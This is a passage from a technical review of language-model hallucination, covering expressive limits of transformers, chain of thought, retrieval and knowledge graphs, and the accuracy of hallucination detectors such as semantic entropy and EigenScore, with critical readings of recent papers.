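| Of these, JavaScript and Rust packages | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspelled names and other traps | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| All | 77% | 51% | 40% |

No model of any size can write code that does something a theorem proves impossible. The hallucination rate for theoretical impossibilities still falls to 32%, because many of the larger models reply that the request is impossible. If the limit forced models to hallucinate, the rate would be near 100% in every column. Premise 3 fails for the replies that acknowledge the impossibility, even though premise 1 holds in its strongest form.

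Nonexistent packages are the harder case, and detecting them takes only a lookup in a list of names. Storage is also unlikely to be the obstacle. By Guo and Li's formula, recognizing real names while accepting only 1% of false ones takes 6.6 bits per name. A registry of three million packages would therefore need about 20 million bits, or 10 million parameters at 2 bits each. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and still invented details for every one of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. The training data is a more likely obstacle, because obscure packages appear in it so rarely that the model has little basis for telling them from packages that were never published.

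Dasu and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognize what is impossible as they get larger. Their data don't separate size from age, because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The best comparison, between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B from the same family, shows almost no effect of size. Both fabricated answers to 46% of all requests. The larger model fabricated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent things (80% against 79%). The improvement from the smallest models to the largest may therefore come more from newer training methods than from size.

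The framing of a request also affected how often models fabricated answers. They did so 64% of the time when the prompt asked for an example for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when it came from someone learning the language. In about 19% of fabrications, the model first gave the correct response, a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but then wrote the code anyway. This figure is rough because the judge and the human labels agreed less well on this kind of detail.

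These requests were designed to elicit errors, and the tests left out the leading closed models, so the 54% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even on the requests that could be met, 5% of responses contained something made up.

### Which explanation fits which hallucination

Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of hallucinations from real conversations and sorted them by cause, so premise 4 has no direct test. The table gives the best-supported explanation for each of four common kinds of hallucination. The entry for citations is the least certain because it relies mostly on an analogy with invented packages.

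| Kind of hallucination | Explanation the evidence favors | Main evidence | Where an expressive limit could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False biography | For obscure people, facts that are missing or rare in the training data, and scoring that rewards a guess. For famous people, failed recall or a stronger false association | The missing-mass bounds; Calderon and colleagues; the New York politicians | Storage, mainly in small models |
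| Invented citation | The model doesn't recognize that a plausible name is false, and training favors an answer over a refusal | Dasu and colleagues, on packages | Storage, though no one has shown it |
| Wrong multi-step inference | Training doesn't find weights that would work | The two-hop experiments; Altabaa and colleagues | Depth, when a model answers a long chain of steps at once |
| Contradiction of the prompt | Frequent associations outweigh the prompt, or attention picks the wrong token | Sun and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Bandwidth, in extremely long prompts |

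## Mitigation: longer computation, tools and retrieval

Expressive limits probably explain few of the hallucinations people encounter, but understanding these limits could still be useful if it helps predict which remedies will work. Each kind of limit suggests a different remedy.

| Limit | Remedy | What the remedy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | None | No program can do better |
| Information passed | Writing down intermediate results | The layer has to look up one value instead of summarizing all of them |
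| Depth | Chain of thought, repeated layers or tools | More consecutive steps, inside or outside the model |
| Storage | Retrieval | The facts are on a disk instead of in the weights |

### What written steps add

Chain of thought became popular in 2022, and theorists explained its benefits later. Kolaitis and Sengupta measure its length with a function f(n), the number of tokens the model writes before it answers a prompt of n tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what different lengths achieve.

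| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little more, and nothing outside L (logarithmic memory) |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, and possibly more |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. The third row includes, for example, tracking the order of five cards through any number of swaps, which a single pass probably can't do once the list of swaps is long enough. The fourth row includes reachability, 2-SAT, Horn-SAT and circuit evaluation, the problems that a single pass probably can't solve for large prompts.

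Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can, with T written steps, compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer evaluates one gate per step, writes down the result, and reads it again when it is an input to a later gate.

The question about the birthday of Chopin's father shows why this also helps with limited bandwidth. Suppose the prompt lists everyone's father and everyone's birthday, and the model has a single attention layer:

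1. The query for Frédéric's token matches the fact about his father, and the model writes "Nicolas".
2. "Nicolas" is now the last token. In the next pass, its query matches the fact about his birthday, and the model writes "15 April 1771".

In the proof with three agents, this means that Faye learns who matters before she sends her message, so she has to send only one value. With a single layer, however, the wording matters, because if the model wrote "Nicolas, who was born on", the last token would no longer identify the person. A model with more layers can handle that wording.

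### The cost of longer chains

A chain of K links, such as "who is K levels above Ana?", takes K written steps if the model writes one name at a time. Peng and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that a single layer can't do much better. It needs at least on the order of

√(n / (Hdp))

steps, where n is the number of people and Hdp measures the size of the layer, as in Theorem 1.

The proof uses a problem called pointer chasing, in which Alice knows one function, Bob knows another, and they have to apply the two alternately, starting from a given name.

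1. If Alice and Bob take turns, each message contains one name, which takes log n bits.
2. If they have one round too few, somebody has to describe many names at once, and the number of bits rises exponentially.
3. Alice and Bob can simulate each written step of the layer with two messages of H(d + 1)p bits.
4. A layer that skipped steps would therefore let them finish in too few rounds with too few bits.

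The proof shows that a chain of K links needs about K steps, for K up to (1/100) × √(n/(Hdp)). Peng and colleagues summarize this as a chain of thought whose length must grow with the square root of the prompt's length, but with the 96-head layer from the earlier example, n must reach about 8 billion before the bound requires two steps. The theorem also covers only one layer, so it has little bearing on how long written reasoning must be in practice.

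Later work gives minimum step counts for more problems. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified kind of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It finds that some problems require written steps even though they are in TC0.

### What models learn from written steps

The results above show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that has learned from short worked solutions can also produce correct long ones. They conclude that it generally can't for problems outside TC0, the class that already limits a single pass. By this stricter standard, chain of thought doesn't get a model past that limit.

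The result has three main assumptions:

- The vocabulary stays the same size, however long the problem is.
- The model encodes positions in one of the usual ways.
- Training works like an idealized learner from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). This learner considers only networks that fit all the short examples perfectly and whose behavior depends on relative positions, and it prefers simple ones.

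The idealized learner succeeds on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a C-RASP program can solve the task. Such programs move information only by counting earlier tokens. Kraus and colleagues prove that, even with a chain of thought, these programs solve only problems in TC0. So for any problem outside TC0, each training length can be paired with a longer test length in such a way that the learner fails on infinitely many of the pairs.

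The longer length could be far more than double, so this is weaker than it may sound. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general method can compute how long the training examples must be, even for tasks a C-RASP program can solve.

The connection between C-RASP and real training is empirical, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it a hypothesis. The evidence for it is fairly good. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models generalized reliably on the tested languages that C-RASP can express and failed on the others. But Altabaa and colleagues found a few exceptions.

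Kraus and colleagues also identify two skills that don't carry over to longer inputs, and they use the theory to find a remedy for each. The first skill is copying arbitrary text, which they make easier by giving every item its own label, called a signpost. The second is finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times, which models also got wrong in the flip-flop experiments. For this, they have the model record each change instead of each value. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the recorded changes are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. It has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it is now 1. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which change came last.

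They prove that a transformer using these two devices and a vocabulary that grows with the problem can learn to simulate any computer program, in the same idealized sense. The number of tokens it writes is proportional to the program's running time plus the length of its input. No real model has an unlimited vocabulary, but a model with a maximum text length of N tokens would need only N/2 signposts.

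They tested the idea on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on solutions of up to 30 or 50 tokens:

- Parity: ordinary written reasoning failed on longer strings. A version that only counts still worked at twice the training length. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are ones.
- Reordering five objects: signposts extended accurate answers to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved this further.
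- Evaluating nested logical formulas: signposts clearly helped.

These results are from the three best training runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so typical runs may do worse. Signposts also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters when the prompt included examples of how to use them. In another test, the same models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without reasoning first. They did much better when comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" recorded each change.

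This is the best example of expressivity theory leading to a remedy, although other researchers had used similar labels since 2021. But the experiments measure accuracy rather than hallucination, and a model that loses its place in a long solution could also output a statement that it has done so.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate less?

If written steps make up for limited depth, reasoning models should improve most on questions that need a lot of computation. Altabaa and colleagues and Schnabel and colleagues largely found this in their tests, where models did far better on the hard tasks when they could reason first.

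The benefit for factual recall is smaller. Thinking helped the models in Calderon and colleagues' study recall some of the facts they had stored, but it can't recover a fact the model never stored, and it doesn't stop the model from guessing. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for three reasoning models on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
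|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |

The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and twice as many false ones. If both rows are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%, which would explain why both numbers rose. OpenAI similarly attributes the result to o3 making more claims overall.

The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of factual claims containing errors was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Both models reason before answering, so the ability to write intermediate steps can't account for the difference. Training is a more likely cause. GPT-5.5's many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience suggest that reasoning hasn't solved hallucination in 2026 models.

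### More layers and repeated layers

A model can also perform more consecutive steps within a single pass. A looped transformer does this by running the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Researchers proposed such models in 2018, well before anyone had described precisely what the looping adds.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log n repetitions are enough to solve reachability, such as whether a series of flights connects two cities, given enough blank tokens to work in. The length of the routes covered doubles with each repetition, so twenty repetitions cover routes of more than a million flights. Writing log n tokens probably wouldn't be enough, because each token depends on the ones before it and the model can't work on all pairs of cities at once.

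Looping can help even when the model was already deep enough. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, sharing weights, which is a form of looping, fixed the two-hop failures without adding layers, so the improvement was in learnability.

### Tools and knowledge graphs

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, another program does the computation, and the result goes into the text. For questions like the one about Chopin's father, the natural tool is a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form (Frédéric Chopin, father, Nicolas Chopin). The model has to identify the starting person and the two relations, and the database then follows the links.

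Peng and colleagues call knowledge graphs "precisely the right tool for performing function composition". They took the Chopin example from a paper by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*. Before the theorem appeared, that paper had proposed using a knowledge graph to correct a model's answers.

A knowledge graph solves several problems, so if adding one reduces hallucination, that doesn't show which problem was the cause. It composes functions reliably and stores facts that the model's weights may lack. Its most useful property may be that it returns nothing when it has no entry, whereas a forward pass always produces probabilities for a next token. The model can still look up the wrong person named Chopin, or ignore an empty result and guess.

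Giving a system the rules of composition can also help it interpret language. In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) considers sentences that can be nested to any depth, such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false" (which is true). Evaluating them is complete for NC1, a class that most theorists believe is larger than TC0. If it is, the theorem by Kraus and colleagues implies that a transformer can't learn to interpret such sentences at every depth. Wei cites a benchmark on which transformers scored 40.6% and systems with built-in rules scored 70.8%.

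The theorem doesn't explain that gap, because its limit concerns unbounded recursion depth and the benchmark's tests stop at 12 levels. Wei also points out that the systems with built-in rules score higher because they never have to learn the hardest part. That matters for studying what neural networks can learn, but if the goal is fewer false answers, it is a good reason to build the rules in.

### Retrieval

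Retrieval adds storage outside the model's parameters. Before the model answers, a search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 2 bits per parameter holds two gigabytes of facts, and a one-terabyte disk holds 500 times as much. Developers have used retrieval with language models since 2020, years before researchers measured how many bits each parameter stores.

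The benefits of retrieval, like those of knowledge graphs, don't prove that storage was the problem, because retrieval also supplies facts that were missing from the training data and can help a model recall facts it has already stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, passages from Wikipedia helped models recall stored facts.

Many search systems have an expressive limit of their own. They turn each document and query into a vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the query's. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the embeddings of 46 documents are evenly spaced around a circle. The two best matches for any query are then always neighbors, so the system can return only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs of documents. This is the same kind of restriction as the softmax bottleneck, with documents in place of tokens.

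Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of embedding dimensions limits which sets of documents a system can return. They used this idea to build a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short documents about what invented people like and queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents, and together the queries cover nearly all pairs of 46 documents. The best embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results, while an old keyword-matching method did very well.

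The dimension limit probably doesn't explain this result, although the theory led directly to the test. Weller and colleagues also optimized the vectors directly, without a language model, to see how many documents a given dimension could handle. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 4,096 dimensions are enough to return any pair from about 250 million documents. Some of the tested models had 4,096 dimensions, and the test needed only the pairs from 46 documents. So the models failed far below the limit, much as language models fail to compute the majority of 200 bits.

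If the search misses the right document, the model has no more relevant information than it did before and can either guess or abstain. Combining embeddings with keyword search avoids some of these misses, and engineers can try it without a theorem about dimensions.

### Turning limits into design rules

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that every limit of this kind should become a design rule. The rule needs a boundary that engineers can calculate in advance, a known cost for crossing it, and an instruction for what to do instead. Guo's main example is a reasoning depth, the horizon, beyond which a model's accuracy collapses:

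- Up to the horizon, use ordinary chain of thought.
- Between one and two times the horizon, generate each step several times and take the majority.
- Beyond that, use a tool.

The thesis mixes theorems with measurements, and the practical rules depend mostly on the measurements.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The horizon grows at most in proportion to the number of layers times the logarithm of the vector size | A proof that assumes a particular pattern of error growth |
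| The horizon is about 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(vector size) | A curve fitted to 12 models on three tasks |
| The horizon of a new model should be between 19 and 31 | A 95% prediction interval from the same data |
| Fine-tuning can't remove the horizon | A theorem with further assumptions, and an experiment in which fine-tuning recovered 3.2 percentage points |

The 12 models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B, and none is a reasoning model. The tasks were adding long numbers, checking proofs and navigating a grid.

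The proved bound and the fitted curve seem to describe different quantities. Guo defines depth as the number of written steps times the number of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so a single written step would exceed its measured horizon of about 27. The measured horizon is apparently a number of digits, proof steps or moves.

The proof in the main text also has a gap. It divides the capacity of a vector, d × O(log n) bits, by the O(log d) bits that each step uses, and gets O(log n). The correct result is larger by a factor of roughly d / log d, or about 341 for a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a corrected bound would allow far deeper reasoning.

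Guo's boldest claim is that no amount of fine-tuning data can raise accuracy much above the horizon divided by the depth of the task, which is about 68% at a depth of 40. The thesis says that this predicts the small gain of 3.2 points, but a 68% ceiling would also allow a much larger gain. The claim also fits badly with Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a transformer of fixed size can track a state through a sequence of any length if it writes enough steps. Some weights therefore have no horizon on such tasks. Guo's theorem can be consistent with that result only because of its assumption about how errors grow, and fine-tuning might change how they grow.

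The rules don't fit the thesis's own example, a legal assistant reasoning through 12 steps with a 3% chance of error at each. Twelve steps are well within the horizon of 27, so the first rule recommends ordinary chain of thought. But the chance of at least one error is 31%, which Guo calls unacceptable for legal work. Generating each step three times should reduce it to about 3.2% if the errors are independent. Guo measured 4.7%, presumably because samples from the same model tend to share mistakes. Repeating each step is useful advice, but the calculation behind it uses only the error rate per step and the number of steps.

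## Detection: recognising questions beyond a model's power

Tools, retrieval and written reasoning take time, so knowing in advance which questions need them would help. Fu and colleagues expected the study of expressive power to improve detection as well as mitigation. A detector built on expressive limits would estimate what a question requires and flag it before the model answers if it exceeds those limits. For example, "Who is nine levels above Ana?" requires nine consecutive lookups. The best models reliably manage five or six without writing anything down, so the detector would call a tool or have the model reason in writing.

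### Estimating what a question demands

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors. They all score answers that the model has already written, and none checks whether the question is beyond the model's power. Guo's rule for choosing between chain of thought and tools is closer to such a check, but it only helps if somebody already knows how deep the task is.

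The proven limits are far too high to use for detection. For a layer the size of GPT-3's, Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees errors only once the prompt contains about 28,700 facts. A practical detector would need measured limits, such as the five or six lookups, and those differ between models and types of question.

Measuring demand also helps very little with factual questions. Every birthday takes the same amount of memory, so a detector that only measures demand can't distinguish a celebrity's birthday from Adam Kalai's. It would need information about what the model learned in training.

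The experiments by Altabaa and colleagues suggest that such a detector would also miss many failures. If each of their seven theories had been used to flag the tasks it classifies as hard, 58 of the language models' 96 failures would have gone unflagged, counting across all pairings of a theory with a task.

### A signal for unfamiliar combinations

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, reports that one type of failure leaves a measurable trace in 18 of 20 runs, while two other types can't be told apart. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and had GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, continue each prompt for 60 tokens. Korun then measured the average lengths of each generated token's fixed input vector and of the last-layer vector from which the model chose the token.

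| Intended failure | Example prompt | Input vector | Last-layer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting, because the prompt gives little context | "It is" | 3.112 | 245.8 |
| Settling on the wrong meaning | "The bank announced record levels of" | 3.112 | 243.6 |
| Compositional novelty, a combination absent from training | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" | 3.223 | 237.3 |

The input vectors for the novel combinations differed significantly from those for the ambiguous prompts in 18 runs, or in 14 after correction for multiple comparisons. The last-layer vectors for the novel combinations were the shortest in 19 runs, but the difference from the weak-context prompts was significant in only 4.

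Korun measured the text the model generated, so the signal appears only after the model has started answering and cannot yet be used to detect hard questions from the prompt. A token's input vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so the longer vectors show only that the model chose rarer words. The prompts were full of rare words, and Korun acknowledges that this could explain the effect. The study also did not check whether the continuations were false. When Korun used the geometry of the input vectors to sort individual tokens into the three types, accuracy was 29.5%, below the 33% expected by chance.

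Even a reliable version would detect combinations missing from the training data rather than an expressive limit, because the model may have been able to learn to handle those combinations.

### Sampling several answers

The best-known detectors ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start from the idea that a model without the relevant knowledge gives arbitrary answers. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their method has three steps:

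1. Sample ten answers, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Put answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, and calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ P(c) × ln P(c).

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in group c. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.3), when all ten differ. The grouping can be wrong. In one example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer.

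Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure disagreement inside the model instead. For each of K answers (they use ten), they take the vector of the last token in a middle layer and subtract the vector's own mean from each of its numbers. Multiplying every vector with every other one gives a K × K table Σ, the covariance matrix of the answers. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI),

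where I is the identity matrix and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. The determinant of Σ is the squared volume of the shape that the K vectors span. When the answers are similar, their vectors point in nearly the same direction, the shape is almost flat, and the score is very low. A high score means that the answers disagree.

Neither method comes from the theory of expressive power. Farquhar and colleagues describe theirs as "grounded in statistics", and EigenScore is based on the formula for the entropy of a normal distribution. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) likewise treats detection as statistical hypothesis testing. None of these methods requires estimating how many steps or facts a question needs.

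### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. In the original tests, semantic entropy averaged 79.0% over 30 combinations of models and datasets, while asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 69.8%.

The results in *OpenHalDet* are considerably lower. The table shows averages over up to eight question-answering datasets, with five samples per question for the methods that need them.

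| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and their probabilities | 62.5% | 66.0% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| EigenScore | Internal vectors for several answers | 62.0% | 64.5% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 68.5% | 63.0% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 76.0% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
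| SAPLMA | A classifier trained on internal vectors and labeled answers | 81.0% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat both sampling methods on all four models. The smaller number of samples may explain part of the drop from 79.0%. Several of the datasets are also multiple choice or reading comprehension, where a model's sampled answers can differ in fewer ways.

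*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used ten samples and three sets of open questions, and semantic entropy did better there, averaging 76.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 71.2% for Mistral 7B. The study mainly examined how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many had used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. When answers were judged instead by a language model, whose judgments agreed more closely with people's, EigenScore's result for Mistral on one dataset fell from 87.3% to 66.9%. (The paper calls this a 30.4% drop, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 23%.) Simple measures of answer length did about as well as the more complex detectors. However, the study counted refusals as hallucinations, so its figures partly measure how well the methods detect abstention.

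### When all the samples agree

Sampling should detect hallucinations well when a model has to guess. If you ask ten times for the birthday of someone who isn't in the training data, you may get ten different dates. But if you ask for the birthday of Chopin's father, the model may skip the father-of step and give the composer's own birthday. If it takes this shortcut every time, all ten answers will be 1 March 1810, and sampling won't reveal the error.

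| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 2.30 | 0.00 | Flagged |
| 1 March 1810 every time | 0.00 | −5.99 | Passed |

The EigenScores are for vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular when the answers differ and identical when they agree. Real vectors for ten dates would be more alike, so the first score would be lower.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not meant for answers that are consistently wrong, including those caused by systematic failures of reasoning. So if an expressive limit leads a model to take the same wrong shortcut every time, the method will miss the error. But an expressive limit can also make a model's answers vary. A model that can't compute whether a long string has an odd number of ones may answer "odd" and "even" about equally often, and sampling would expose that.

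Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested detectors on trivia and science questions with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all four models and both datasets.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, consistent errors |
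|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Trained classifier on the model's internal vectors | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| The same, plus a second model's vectors | 89–98% | 81–93% |

Semantic entropy scores very low on consistent errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having samples that agree. The other detectors also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because they don't compare samples. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

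Models often disagree on these questions. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. This would be expected if the errors came from each model's training, but it doesn't rule out a limit that both models share, since two models can fail at the same computation and give different wrong answers. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, and don't mention expressive limits.

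Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, write that entropy measures "fail completely" on confident hallucinations. They recommend measuring calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Calibration error can show that a model is overconfident in general, but measuring it requires answers already known to be right or wrong, and it can't identify which new answers are false.

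### What labeled errors add

The trained classifiers in these comparisons learned from answers labeled as true or false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi and colleagues ask how much such labels matter in principle. They imagine a list of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Each world is defined by the set of statements that are true in it. A detector reads true statements about the actual world one at a time and eventually sees all of them. It can also look up whether a statement is true in any given world, and whether the model can output it. After each statement it reads, the detector guesses whether the model can output anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

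They prove that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could work out from the same examples which world is the actual one. One direction is easy, since a learner that knows the world can compare the model's outputs with it. For the other direction, the learner uses the detector as a tool:

1. Discard every world in which one of the examples is false. This eventually removes each world that lacks a true statement.
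2. The wrong worlds that survive contain everything true plus some falsehoods. Present each remaining world to the detector as if it were a model's set of outputs, and discard it if the detector reports a hallucination.
3. Choose the first world left on the list.

Identifying a world from true statements alone is known to be impossible for most collections of worlds. The paper's example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, is an exception. The smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the world, so detection is possible, and the paper's claim that no detector can succeed is wrong.

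A library catalog illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that in world n, only the books numbered 1 to n exist, and that in one further world there is a book for every number. The model claims that every number has a book. An adversary shows the detector book 1 repeatedly. This might be world 1, where the model's claim is a hallucination, so the detector must eventually report one. The adversary then repeats book 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then book 3, and so on. Every book eventually appears, so this is the world where all of them exist, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms about a model that was right all along.

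If the examples include false statements labeled as false, the detector only has to wait for one that the model can output. Every false statement appears eventually, so this method works for any list of worlds.

The impossibility comes from the data, because Karbasi and colleagues place no limit on the detector's computing power. Their result also concerns whether a model can ever output a falsehood, and real models clearly can. Ranking individual answers better than chance is a much easier goal, and semantic entropy achieves it without labels. Still, the theorem supports using labeled errors, and SAPLMA's results are consistent with that. Labels are less useful when the new questions differ from the labeled ones. In Tan and colleagues' tests, classifiers scored 69–79% on consistent errors when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, compared with 75–86% when trained and tested on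 the same dataset.

### Checking an answer and finding it

Another way to detect errors is to have a model check the answer. Sikka and Sikka argue that checking an answer is often at least as hard as finding it, but the difficulty depends on how much evidence the answer contains.

A single forward pass probably can't determine whether a series of flights connects two cities if the flight network is large enough. But if the answer lists the flights, a checker only has to confirm that each one is in the prompt and starts where the previous one ended. These checks don't depend on each other, so a model can do them all at once, and a longer route doesn't require more layers.

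Checking an answer that is just "Yes" is as hard as solving the problem, because you could solve the problem by asking a checker that is always correct whether "Yes" is right. A "No" can come with evidence too: a list of cities that includes the starting point but not the destination, with no flight from any city on the list to a city off it.

The same reasoning applies to chain of thought. Evaluating a large circuit probably takes more consecutive steps than one pass allows. But if the model has written down the output of every gate, a single pass can in principle check all the gates at once, since each output depends only on that gate's inputs. So a model can check work that it couldn't have done in one pass, if training has found weights for the check. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that written reasoning hides the signals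 other detectors rely on, which may make those detectors less useful.

Self-checking is less promising for facts the model never stored. By Guo and Li's formula, rejecting 99% of false birthdays takes more than three quarters of the memory needed to store the dates. A model without that information has no basis for checking its own answer. Checking may help more when the model has stored a fact but failed to recall it, as in the experiments on hidden knowledge.

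The evidence on self-checks is mixed. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, asking a model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 76–82% on grade-school mathematics and 68–77% on question answering, but only 58–71% on university-level science problems. The mathematics and science answers both included written steps.
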